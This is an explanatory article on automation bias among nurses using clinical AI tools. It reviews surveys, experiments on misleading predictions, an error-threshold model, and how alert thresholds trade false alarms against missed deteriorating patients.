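# Automation Bias and Professional Judgment in Nursing: AI Tools, Competency and Governance

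## Nursing judgment, the AI tools nurses use, and automation bias

Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, so that the user repeats the tool's errors. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It has become a problem in nursing because hospitals now use AI during much of a nurse's shift. Software estimates which patients will deteriorate, drafts notes, monitors rooms, sets the roster and, in some places, talks to patients, but the nurse remains accountable for the care.

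### What nurses decide

A doctor usually makes the medical diagnosis and orders drugs and procedures, while the registered nurse at the bedside makes other decisions throughout the shift. In assessing patients, the nurse decides what to look at, how often, and what the findings mean. A nurse with several patients also sets priorities by deciding who can wait. Because the doctor is seldom in the room, it is largely the nurse who decides when to escalate, which means calling a doctor or the hospital's rapid response team (staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse).

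Nurses also need to use judgment with orders, and should hold and question a dose that looks wrong for the patient. ANA-New York, the state association of the American Nurses Association, applies the same rule to AI. It says nurses must question an output that does not seem "quite right" and that they remain responsible for their own actions.

Professional judgment is a nurse's own reasoned conclusion about a patient's condition and the care it calls for. The nurse is accountable for that conclusion. In 2006, after reviewing nearly 200 studies, the US nursing scholar Christine Tanner published a widely taught model of how nurses reach such conclusions. Its four parts are noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting.

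Take an invented patient, a man of 68 two days after bowel surgery.

- **Noticing.** The nurse finds him quieter than yesterday, when he complained about the food, and counts 24 breaths a minute where the morning chart shows 16. His temperature is normal.
- **Interpreting.** Pain could explain the fast breathing, but he says he has none. Opioids could explain the quietness, but they slow breathing. He has also passed little urine. Together the signs fit early sepsis, a dangerous response of the body to infection, and a normal temperature does not rule it out.
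- **Responding.** The nurse repeats the vital signs, calls the surgeon, asks about blood tests and hands a routine dressing change to a colleague.
- **Reflecting.** At the bedside the nurse watches whether treatment helps and adjusts. After the shift comes the slower lesson, that in this man the first sign was a missing complaint.

Tanner argues that what a nurse notices depends on what the nurse expected to see, which comes from experience and from knowing the patient. Someone who had not met this man the day before would have had no reason to find his silence odd. An alert can direct a nurse's attention before the nurse has noticed anything, and a risk score is already a partial interpretation of the patient's condition.

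### What the tools hand to the nurse

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, Wells and Park (2026) list the AI that nurses encounter at work. The institute is a critic of the AI industry. Wells and Park call AI a marketing term and write of "an experimental push by AI firms" into patient care. The institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes a research programme on how the technology affects patient safety, worker dignity and public spending. Wells and Park's report is good evidence of what nurses encounter and complain about, but weaker evidence of how often the tools help.

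The inventory draws on tools that nurses named in focus groups and on industry and news sources, with corrections from a workshop. That method can show that a tool is in use somewhere, but not how common it is. The report's opening scene follows Susan, a fictional night nurse who deals with at least eight kinds of AI between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. She is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so the number is an illustration, not a measured average.

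Wells and Park left out older scores such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs, and the Braden scale, which rates the risk of pressure sores. Experts chose the criteria for these scores rather than training a model on data to find them. Leaving them out is reasonable in an inventory of AI, but the distinction matters less for automation bias, since a nurse can also rely too heavily on a score designed by experts.

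For a nurse's judgment, the useful way to sort the tools is by what they hand over.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, risk scores or recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, an overview in a nursing journal, lists its uses as interpreting complex patient data, identifying possible complications and personalising care. One type, the early-warning tool, estimates the risk that a patient will soon deteriorate. UCLA Health is preparing tools to predict other events, namely falls, suicide and workplace violence.

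A score can also lead staff to check some patients less. Emergency staff at the University of California once put every patient through a laborious sepsis protocol, with repeated checks and fluids. They now use a sepsis model to help "weed out" patients who are not seriously at risk. This gives nurses more time for the sickest patients, but a patient whose score is wrongly low can miss checks that everyone used to get.

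In September 2026, Oracle Health launched an AI agent for hospital nurses that offers voice-driven search of the record, patient summaries and bedside charting, according to Pennic (2026) in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*. Its competitor Epic Systems has worked with Microsoft and Abridge on software that suggests clinical data and pre-fills it in the record, according to the American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look*. At UCLA, a small group of nurses tested Epic's summaries and sent the company feedback.

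Most of this is generative AI. In *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education*, Hartin and Baretta (2026) distinguish generative AI, which produces new content in answer to a prompt, from decision support, which applies preset rules, predictive models or machine learning within the clinical workflow. A nurse can accept or doubt a score as a single number, but has to check each sentence of a generated summary because one may be wrong even when the rest are right.

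Wells and Park examine Oxevision, a camera-based system that measures a patient's pulse and breathing without contact. Such a monitoring signal takes the place of a nurse looking in on the patient. In the composite story, an alert from a remote "virtual nurse", whose name and location Susan never learns, interrupts her check on one patient and sends her to another at risk of falling. The alert therefore sets her priorities as well as informing her.

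Timpani, another of the tools that Wells and Park study closely, schedules nurses. Hospitals use such software for their own employees, and Tech Policy Press' *AI, Gig Work and the Future of Nursing* adds that technology has also brought in nurses who are in effect gig workers. Susan spends a week looking for someone with the authority to override her schedule and finds nobody. Although a schedule contains no clinical advice, it affects the number of patients per nurse, which determines how much time nurses have to check anything, including the output of the other tools.

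**An agent that talks to patients.** Susan's least favourite tool is an "AI nurse" on a screen that is supposed to ease discharge. It cannot understand one older man's accent, and he throws a shoe at it, still unsure how to follow up with his specialists. Nurses see the output of the other kinds of tool before acting on it, but this one may give a patient wrong advice that the nurse learns of later or not at all.

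### How many nurses use AI

In *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, an October 2026 trade report, Twenter (2026) reported that 32% of nurses use AI daily. The same figure appears in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), but there it covers only nurses who used AI *multiple times* a day, up from 16% in 2025. In that survey, 44% of nurses used generative AI at work at least once a day. Weekly use rose from 46% to 70% in a year, and the share who never used AI at work fell from 34% to 18%.

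The sample was small. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 152 nurses and 203 doctors in the United States through online panels from 11 to 14 March 2026, according to an announcement by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software and information services to hospitals. With 152 nurses, the 32% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, even if the panel represented the profession perfectly.

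Other surveys also point to growth, but they report widely different levels of use. Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026), from a hiring platform, found that 44% of nurses use AI at work at all, up from 15% a year before. This coincidentally matches Wolters Kluwer's 44% for daily use. The Incredible Health survey covered 2,240 US nurses, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, surveyed 692 nurses and 2,065 physicians across 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports that 41% of those nurses used AI for work, compared with 57% of the physicians. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports the highest use. Of the more than 500 US nurses it surveyed, more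 than three quarters used AI in their daily work and nearly 65% used more AI tools than a year earlier, though McKinsey counts only about 10% as "superusers".

The range from 41% to over 75% probably reflects different questions and respondents more than real disagreement. A more serious problem is that these surveys mostly capture tools a nurse chooses to open. Wolters Kluwer's question on frequency was about generative AI. In the Incredible Health survey, 65% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and 34% used healthcare-specific tools. The leading tasks were charting and patient education, at 37% each, and only 13% mentioned clinical decision support. A nurse whose patients all have a sepsis score calculated in the background may not think of that as "using AI". The surveys therefore probably understate how many nurses work with predictions and alerts, where a wrong output can directly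 affect whether a patient gets help.

### Automation bias and what it is not

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s. In an experiment they published with a colleague in 1999, people monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without. They missed events the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

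Mosier and colleagues formally define automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. This bias leads to two kinds of error.

A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from a tool. Suppose a sepsis alert appears for a woman with heart failure who is breathless and has a racing pulse because she has just walked back from the bathroom. The nurse starts the standing sepsis protocol, which includes a large volume of intravenous fluid, without asking what the patient was doing before the alert. The patient has no infection, and the extra fluid can worsen her heart failure.

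An *omission error* is failing to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, the man who had bowel surgery might have a low risk score on the screen. The nurse sees that he is quiet, sees the score and goes on to the next room. Nobody advised against calling the surgeon, but the nurse relied on the absence of an alert instead of counting his breaths and asking about his urine.

Automation bias and complacency are worth distinguishing, though researchers often conflate them. One definition that Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite, for example, combines them in the phrase "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident". Complacency is reduced watchfulness over a tool that has usually worked. A nurse who no longer checks the monitor's pulse reading against the pulse at the patient's wrist is complacent even when the monitor is correct. Automation bias concerns the decision, and it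 can affect an alert nurse who accepts a tool's score as the answer because it looks more expert than a hunch.

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, is also distinct from automation bias. It develops over time and would be apparent even with the software switched off, whereas automation bias can affect a nurse with intact skills on the first day a tool is used.

Trust in a tool is sometimes justified. Nurses rightly accept the laboratory's blood test results without re-running the tests. Over-reliance means following a tool more often than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. The opposite error, which the research literature calls disuse, is rejecting a tool that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

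Agreeing with a tool is therefore not in itself a bias, and a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of one. If a tool gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 90 of 100 cases, one nurse might follow it in exactly those 90 and reject the 10 errors, and so be right every time. A second nurse might also agree with it 90 times, but accept all 10 errors and reject 10 pieces of good advice. That nurse would be right 80 times, which is worse than always following the tool. An audit that counted only agreement would give both nurses the same score, so telling them apart requires checking the cases where the tool was wrong.

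An error shared by a nurse and an AI tool does not prove automation bias. The nurse may have examined the patient carefully and independently reached the same wrong conclusion, or the signs that would have exposed the mistake may not have appeared yet. The error reflects automation bias only if the tool's output replaced the nurse's own examination and judgment.

Asking people how they check an algorithm's output is not a reliable way to learn what they do. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people select job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores, some of which were biased. When asked directly, about 60% of those who got biased scores had not noticed the bias. Yet as a group, they changed more of the scores than the people who got fair ones. The task was hiring, not nursing, but this gap between what people report and what they do is a reason for caution with any survey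 where clinicians describe their own checking.

The same paper discusses an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general tendency to follow the algorithm. However, participants followed negative advice more readily when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Some apparent deference to a machine may therefore be people accepting advice that confirms what they already believe. For example, a nurse who already suspects a patient of exaggerating may accept a low score more readily.

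To learn how these tools alter judgment in practice, and how often for the worse, researchers therefore need to observe what nurses do when the output is wrong. A second question is what nurses should be required to know before they work with such tools, but nursing schools have mostly focused on a different one. Of the 119 papers on generative AI in nursing education that Hartin and Baretta reviewed, 84% treated it mainly as a content generator and a threat to academic integrity.

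The third is who should govern the tools by choosing them, testing them and withdrawing them if they fail. In a 2026 Nurse.org survey, described in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 22% of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care. Only 19% believed that nurses had a real say in which tools their workplace adopts, 40% said nurses had no meaningful input, and the rest were unsure. Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, reports that the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise wants bedside nurses to take part in those decisions. The Enterprise is the umbrella body of the American Nurses Association, which issued its own consensus report on AI in 2026.

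## How an AI prediction changes a nurse's assessment

A misleading AI prediction can lead a nurse to an assessment that the evidence on the same screen does not support. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which a wrong risk figure, shown beside the data, led people to misjudge patients they would have judged easily without AI. Their full paper, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, reports one of the largest experiments of its kind, according to *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) from Ohio State University, where the three are systems engineers.

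### Ten patients, with and without a prediction

The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases in the role of someone monitoring patients remotely. Every case came with a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, as Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains. An AI early-warning tool then added one of four levels of help:

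- nothing
- a prediction, shown as a percentage with a solid red bar, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations marking the data that bore on the patient's condition
- the prediction and the annotations together

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10 (the scale is 1 to 10 in the authors' own article). They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

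Participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Neither the participants nor the algorithm had been better on every case, and the algorithm did poorly on some patients whom people found easy. Misleading predictions on those easy cases led participants to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, although participants and the algorithm might have compensated for each other's weaknesses.

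Performance can fall by more than 100% here because participants gave ratings, so the measure isn't the share of correct answers. Morey and colleagues report the percentages in their article without the formula, and a 120% loss could mean at least two things. It could mean that the error grew by 120%. If the ideal rating for an emergency patient is 10 and a nurse without AI gives 7, the error is 3 points. An error 120% larger is 6.6 points, which makes the rating 3.4. The loss could also mean that nurses became worse at telling patients apart. If the average rating without AI is 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, the gap is 3 points. A 100% loss closes that gap, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that nurses worry slightly more about the stable patients than about those in danger. Performance is very poor on either reading, but neither means that every participant got every case wrong.

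Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. On their own, the annotations had the same kind of effect as the prediction, but weaker. Rayo said the red bar "swept everything else away". In this experiment, wrong scores still swayed nurses even though the relevant data were always visible and, in some conditions, the tool pointed to them.

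### Effort, attention and the student sample

Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI's output changed how the students thought about the patient. They reject the explanations that the students were not trying or were consciously leaving the decision to the AI. Their follow-on analyses suggest that the students did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence in their article. People can miss a bad prediction because the score misled them despite a careful reading of the chart, or because they were in a hurry and never looked at it. The article doesn't report how long people spent on each case or which data they opened, which would help to separate the two explanations. The first is still plausible. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which some people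 followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, which researchers have called "looking but not seeing". This fits the definition of automation bias, because a tool's output can replace the weighing of information even when people have looked at all of it. If this is what happens, reminding nurses to check the chart will not be enough.

The sample is a bigger limitation. Only 12 participants, fewer than 3%, were licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and they took part through a course activity. Rayo sees the use of nursing students as a strength because they are among the people who will use such tools. The analysis adjusted for clinical experience, but with so few licensed nurses, no adjustment can show much about how 20 years on a ward would affect the results.

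Earlier experiments give a reason to expect smaller effects among working nurses. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had online crowdworkers do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four that found no bias, experts did tasks that matched their work. The few studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The Ohio State students fall between these two groups, because they were learning to do this task but no patient depended on their answers.

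The experimental setting also removed much of the information nurses use. Participants could not walk over to the bed, ask a question or find that a talkative patient had gone quiet, so the experiment tested what Christine Tanner calls interpreting far more than what she calls noticing. A nurse at the bedside has more evidence that could contradict a bad score, but less time to gather it.

### Testing nurses and tools together

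Morey and colleagues' method, joint activity testing, tests people and a tool together on cases where the tool does well, moderately and badly. The tester needs cases with known outcomes that cover this range. Intended users judge the cases with and without the tool, and the tester reports the tool's effect separately for each level of performance. Morey and colleagues have used the method since 2020 in several fields, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants.

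Reporting results separately for good and misleading advice matters because an average can hide harm. In a hypothetical ward test with 100 patients, a tool gives good advice on 90 and misleading advice on 10. Without the tool, nurses correctly judge 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, for a total of 80. With it, they correctly judge 86 of the 90 but only 1 of the 10, for a total of 87. A hospital that saw only the totals would buy the tool. But if the 10 patients have unusual sepsis, the harm from misjudging more of them may outweigh the overall improvement.

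According to Ohio State University's summary of the paper, evaluators should at a minimum measure people and AI together, across the full range of AI performance. In their own article, the researchers also warn that vendors will want to patch the failures they find in testing, but no test covers everything and a patch can introduce new faults. The researchers would rather have evaluation help staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw.

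The method's inventors acknowledge that it takes planning and expertise, and that it is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored records. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. For a small hospital, finding enough cases on which a vendor's tool fails may be the hardest part.

Joint activity testing also does not measure how often a tool fails. The Ohio State result describes what happens when a prediction is misleading, but a hospital still needs to know whether that is one prediction in five or one in five hundred. The researchers, who devised the method, make the strong claim that it is currently the only reliable way to predict how people and AI will perform together. A trial on real wards would measure what happens to patients, which a test using historical cases cannot, but months of it might not produce enough of the rare failures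 that a joint test can include on purpose.

### Right and wrong advice about wounds

A German research group has gathered evidence from working clinicians on wound assessment, much of which is done by nurses. The clinicians had to decide from a photograph whether the skin at the edge of a chronic wound was macerated, meaning softened by too much moisture. The group has published more than one paper on this task, each reporting a different sample.

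Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, analysed 210 participants (133 nurses and 77 physicians). Each judged six images alone as a baseline, then six with a recommendation from an AI system. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers told participants to expect recommendations, but not that some could be incorrect. Specialists at two university hospitals had determined the correct answers beforehand.

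On average, participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations ("not sure" counted as half an agreement). This is an upper limit on automation bias, since some of them would have made the same mistake unaided. The clearest difference was between people with a certificate in wound care, who accepted 29% of the wrong advice, and those without one, who accepted 46%. People who had done better on the baseline images also accepted less of it, while those who saw more benefit in the system accepted more. So the clinicians with the most to gain from the tool were also the most likely to follow its mistakes. Nurses who choose to specialise in wounds may differ from others in more than their training, so the certificate may not fully explain the gap.

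*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses. It measured whether the final decision was correct, so the analysis covers both good and bad advice. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the advice was correct than when it was incorrect. For example, if people are right half the time with incorrect advice (odds of 1 to 1), they would be right about 91% of the time with correct advice (odds of 10 to 1). Introducing the AI had no clear overall effect compared with the baseline, but gains on some images may have offset losses on others.

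The two samples may overlap, so the papers should not count as independent confirmations of each other. The papers also differ on whether profession matters. In the 2024 paper, physicians agreed with wrong advice less often than nurses after adjustment for training and other factors, though the raw averages were almost the same, at 37.5% and 39.4%. In the 2026 paper, profession had no significant effect. Together, these results are weak support for the claim that nurses are more easily misled than physicians.

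Longer work experience was associated with more correct decisions in the 2026 paper, with an odds ratio of 1.89. Studies of other clinicians mostly agree. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% correct to 19.8%, and the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still severe loss. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* covered primary-care physicians and medical students diagnosing ear infections. It used an index of automation bias in which any value above 1 means that the AI was misleading people. The index was highest among students,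 at 1.4, and fell to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience.

Morey and colleagues nevertheless maintain that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake. Both findings can be true, because experience lowers a group's average error rate, but many senior people still follow a bad score. A charge nurse therefore cannot assume that putting an experienced colleague on the shift removes the risk.

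### Time pressure, workload and complexity

The evidence that haste makes people rely more on a tool is more limited than might be expected, and very little of it comes from nurses, who rarely assess patients in quiet conditions. Kücking and colleagues deliberately removed workload and time pressure from their 2024 study to isolate traits of the decision maker.

The most direct test of time pressure was *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), in which 28 pathology experts, a mix of physicians and non-physician staff, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. For half of the images, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen. The researchers counted automation bias only when an expert who had been right alone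 switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. It happened equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each, but the mistakes were larger under time pressure. In those cases, the experts' estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few for a firm conclusion. Overall, the AI improved accuracy, and in 29 estimates it corrected an expert's initial mistake.

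The 7% figure and the wound study's 39% were calculated differently, so the gap between them does not show that pathologists were more careful. The pathology team divided by all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, and excluded anyone who had been wrong from the start. The wound team looked only at cases where the AI's advice was wrong and counted every agreement with it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 28 people's data again. The AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under the countdown. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has been shown. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Outside medicine, one study found more dependence on automation under time pressure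 and another found less.

A countdown poorly imitates the time pressure of a shift, which comes from other patients and may mainly affect whether a nurse looks at a patient at all. The Ohio State experiment could not capture this effect because participants had to look at each case they were given to rate. The pathology and wound experiments worked the same way, so all three may understate the omission errors that occur when a tool's output determines which patients get a visit.

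The evidence that task complexity increases automation bias is also weaker than one might expect. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine prescribing tasks on a simulated system with alerts. The alerts came from conventional decision support, not AI, and the students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of tasks. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the system failed to flag the dangerous prescription and flagged a safe drug instead, the students missed the danger in 78% of tasks. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of tasks, compared with 7% without alerts. The simple tasks contained six pieces of clinical information and the complex ones 17. Neither complexity nor an interruption to calculate a dose affected automation bias.

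The result does not rule out an effect of complexity. The students were about 24 years old, most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and they missed half the dangers even in simple tasks. The effect of added complexity may be detectable only when the simple version of a task is easy for its users.

Research on workload has mostly measured how demanding clinicians find AI, not how that demand affects their decisions. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 professionals. They found that decision support had mixed effects on workload or even increased it, and they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. One explanation is that checking the output adds work. None of the 21 studies measured automation bias with a validated instrument, so the review cannot show whether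 nurses follow more bad advice when they are busier.

Researchers have begun to recruit more nurses, but not always for nursing tasks. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which 59 of the 68 participants were registered nurses. The cases required primary-care diagnoses, which, as the paper acknowledges, registered nurses do not ordinarily make on their own. A far more useful experiment would vary the number of patients per nurse and record what happens when an early-warning tool is wrong.

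### How accurate a tool would have to be

If nurses will follow some wrong advice whatever the hospital does, one response is to demand a more accurate tool. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, offers a model for working out how accurate. Let A be the tool's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right, and let R be the share of its advice that the nurse follows. Then

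Error = R(1 − A)

The tool is wrong in a share 1 − A of cases, and its mistake becomes the nurse's mistake when the nurse follows it. R rises with the tool's accuracy and with the complexity of the task, and it is lower for experienced nurses. For a novice on a highly complex task,

R = (0.471 + 0.20) + (0.201 + 0.10)A = 0.671 + 0.301A

The 0.471 is a baseline level of reliance, and the 0.201 is the extra reliance that comes with accuracy. Complexity raises these to 0.671 and 0.301. If the tool is right 70% of the time, reliance (R) with complexity included is 0.671 + 0.301 × 0.7, or 0.88. Multiplying this by 0.3, the share of the time the tool is wrong, gives an error of about 26%. The error is 41% at 50% accuracy and 10% at 89.4% accuracy.

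This version assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right, so every error comes from the tool. Tajima therefore also analyses a joint form that includes p, the nurse's own accuracy:

Error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

The second term covers the cases in which the nurse overrides the tool and is wrong. Rearranging gives

Error = (1 − p) − R(A − p)

The first part, 1 − p, is the error rate of the nurse working alone. If the nurse follows any of the tool's advice, the nurse is more accurate with the tool than alone exactly when A is greater than p. How often the nurse follows the tool affects only the size of the gain or loss. The table applies this to the novice on a complex task, with p set at 0.8. This is close to 79.3%, the average unaided accuracy that Tajima quotes from a separate wound study, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans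 and artificial intelligence* (Kucking, Hubner and Busch, 2025).

| Tool's accuracy (A) | Share of advice followed (R) | Error if the nurse alone is always right | Error of the pair if p = 0.8 | Error of the nurse alone if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 41% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.894 | 0.94 | 10% | 11% | 20% |

A fixed target such as "under 10% error" can therefore lead a hospital to reject a helpful tool or accept a harmful one. If a novice is right only 60% of the time on a complex task, using a tool with 70% accuracy would cut the error rate from 40% to 31%, which is still far above the target. If a nurse is right 95% of the time, a tool with 89.4% accuracy would roughly meet the target but double the nurse's errors, from 5% to about 10%.

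p also changes with working conditions. In *The PERFORM Study*, resident physicians in obstetrics and gynaecology, working without AI advice, answered 73.2% of clinical scenarios correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. If something similar happens to nurses, a tool that worsens their decisions when they have enough time could improve them when they are rushed. Relying more on the tool under time pressure would then be partly sensible, even though it would make each of the tool's mistakes more harmful.

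The rule that A must exceed p assumes that nurses cannot tell good advice from bad, because the model uses the same R whether the advice is right or wrong. The error rate of nurse and tool together is then a weighted average of their separate error rates, so it can never be lower than both. If nurses can sometimes recognise bad advice, the rule no longer holds. Suppose the tool is right 70% of the time and the nurse 80%, and the nurse follows 95% of the right advice but only half of the wrong advice. Together they are wrong in about 19% of cases, slightly better than the nurse alone, even though the tool is less accurate than the nurse. Tajima also tests a variant of the simpler formula in which clinicians catch some of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed. If they catch half of it, the tool accuracy needed to keep a novice's error on complex tasks below 20% falls from 0.779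 to 0.516. Helping nurses to recognise bad output may therefore reduce errors as much as a large improvement in the software.

The Ohio State participants, who did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, resembled the nurses in Tajima's basic model. The German clinicians differed from those nurses, accepting about 39% of the wrong advice, less than half the rate for the model's novice.

The difference may be partly due to where the numbers come from. Tajima fitted the 0.471 and the 0.201 to nine data points from three experiments, in which 3,502 crowdworkers with no clinical training predicted, with an algorithm's help, whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. The experiments largely measured reliance as agreement with the algorithm, which includes people who had reached the same answer independently. The other coefficients, including the 0.20 and 0.10 for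 complexity, are assumptions. If complexity made no difference, as Lyell and colleagues found for their medical students, the novice's error with a 70% accurate tool would be about 22% instead of 26%.

Tajima acknowledges this and presents the thresholds as illustrations, more useful for ranking situations than for setting a standard. The paper also gives an accuracy of 50 to 70% for general-purpose language models on complex clinical tasks, but that range comes from two articles published in 2024, one of them about GPT-4. A hospital would need to know how accurate its own tool is on its own patients.

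Even then, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to an early-warning tool, because most patients do not deteriorate. Suppose 5 of 100 patients on a ward deteriorate. Software that never gives a warning misses all 5 but is right about the other 95, so its accuracy is 0.95, which is above the model's threshold of 0.894.

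## False alarms, missed warnings and what nurses notice themselves

An early-warning tool with high overall accuracy can still miss deteriorating patients, so judging it requires at least two other figures. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients the tool flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it does not flag. When a hospital changes the alert threshold, it usually improves one and worsens the other.

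### From chart to alert

Developers build such a tool by taking past patients' records, marking who deteriorated and fitting a model that gives high scores to charts resembling those of the patients who did. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the model behind the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, a health system based in California. The developers used data from 649,418 hospitalisations, and the model recalculates each patient's score every hour.

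Epic's current sepsis model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, though a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The model draws on 66 features of the chart, including vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and the assessments that nurses enter (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). An alert appears when a patient's score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

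A model can respond to a trend before any single reading is alarming. In Hagland's interview, Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A simple alarm sounds at 125, but software can connect the earlier rise with a borderline fever, one episode of vomiting in the nurse's notes and a past wound infection the patient forgot to mention.

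Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50. It also flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95 patients, so only 40 of its 135 alerts (30%) are correct. Of the 865 patients it doesn't flag, 10 deteriorate. The table compares these results with invented figures for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Missed patients |
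|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 45 | 190 | 19% | 5 of 765 without an alert |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 of 865 without an alert |
| High | 60% | 98% | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 of 951 without an alert |

Most alerts at the middle threshold are false because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to 1. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two thirds of the alerts would be true.

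With the middle threshold, a nurse who answers ten alerts finds a deteriorating patient about three times, while patients without an alert stay well almost 99% of the time. Nurses might understandably develop alert fatigue, responding less to alerts after many false or unhelpful ones, and also come to rely on the absence of an alert. Both habits are dangerous because a patient with an alert has a 30% risk of deteriorating, compared with 5% among all patients, and the 10 missed patients are a fifth of everyone who deteriorates.

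False reassurance is most dangerous when the nurse has already noticed a worrying sign. If the nurse's own examination suggests a 30% risk, 30 of 100 such patients will deteriorate. The tool will give no alert for 6 of them, or for 63 of the 70 who stay well. The risk for a patient without an alert is therefore 6 in 69, or about 9%, which is lower than the nurse thought but still higher than the 5% for an average patient. The true risk may be higher than 9%, because the calculation assumes that the tool works as well on these patients as on others, and it may not if the sign that worried the nurse is missing from the chart.

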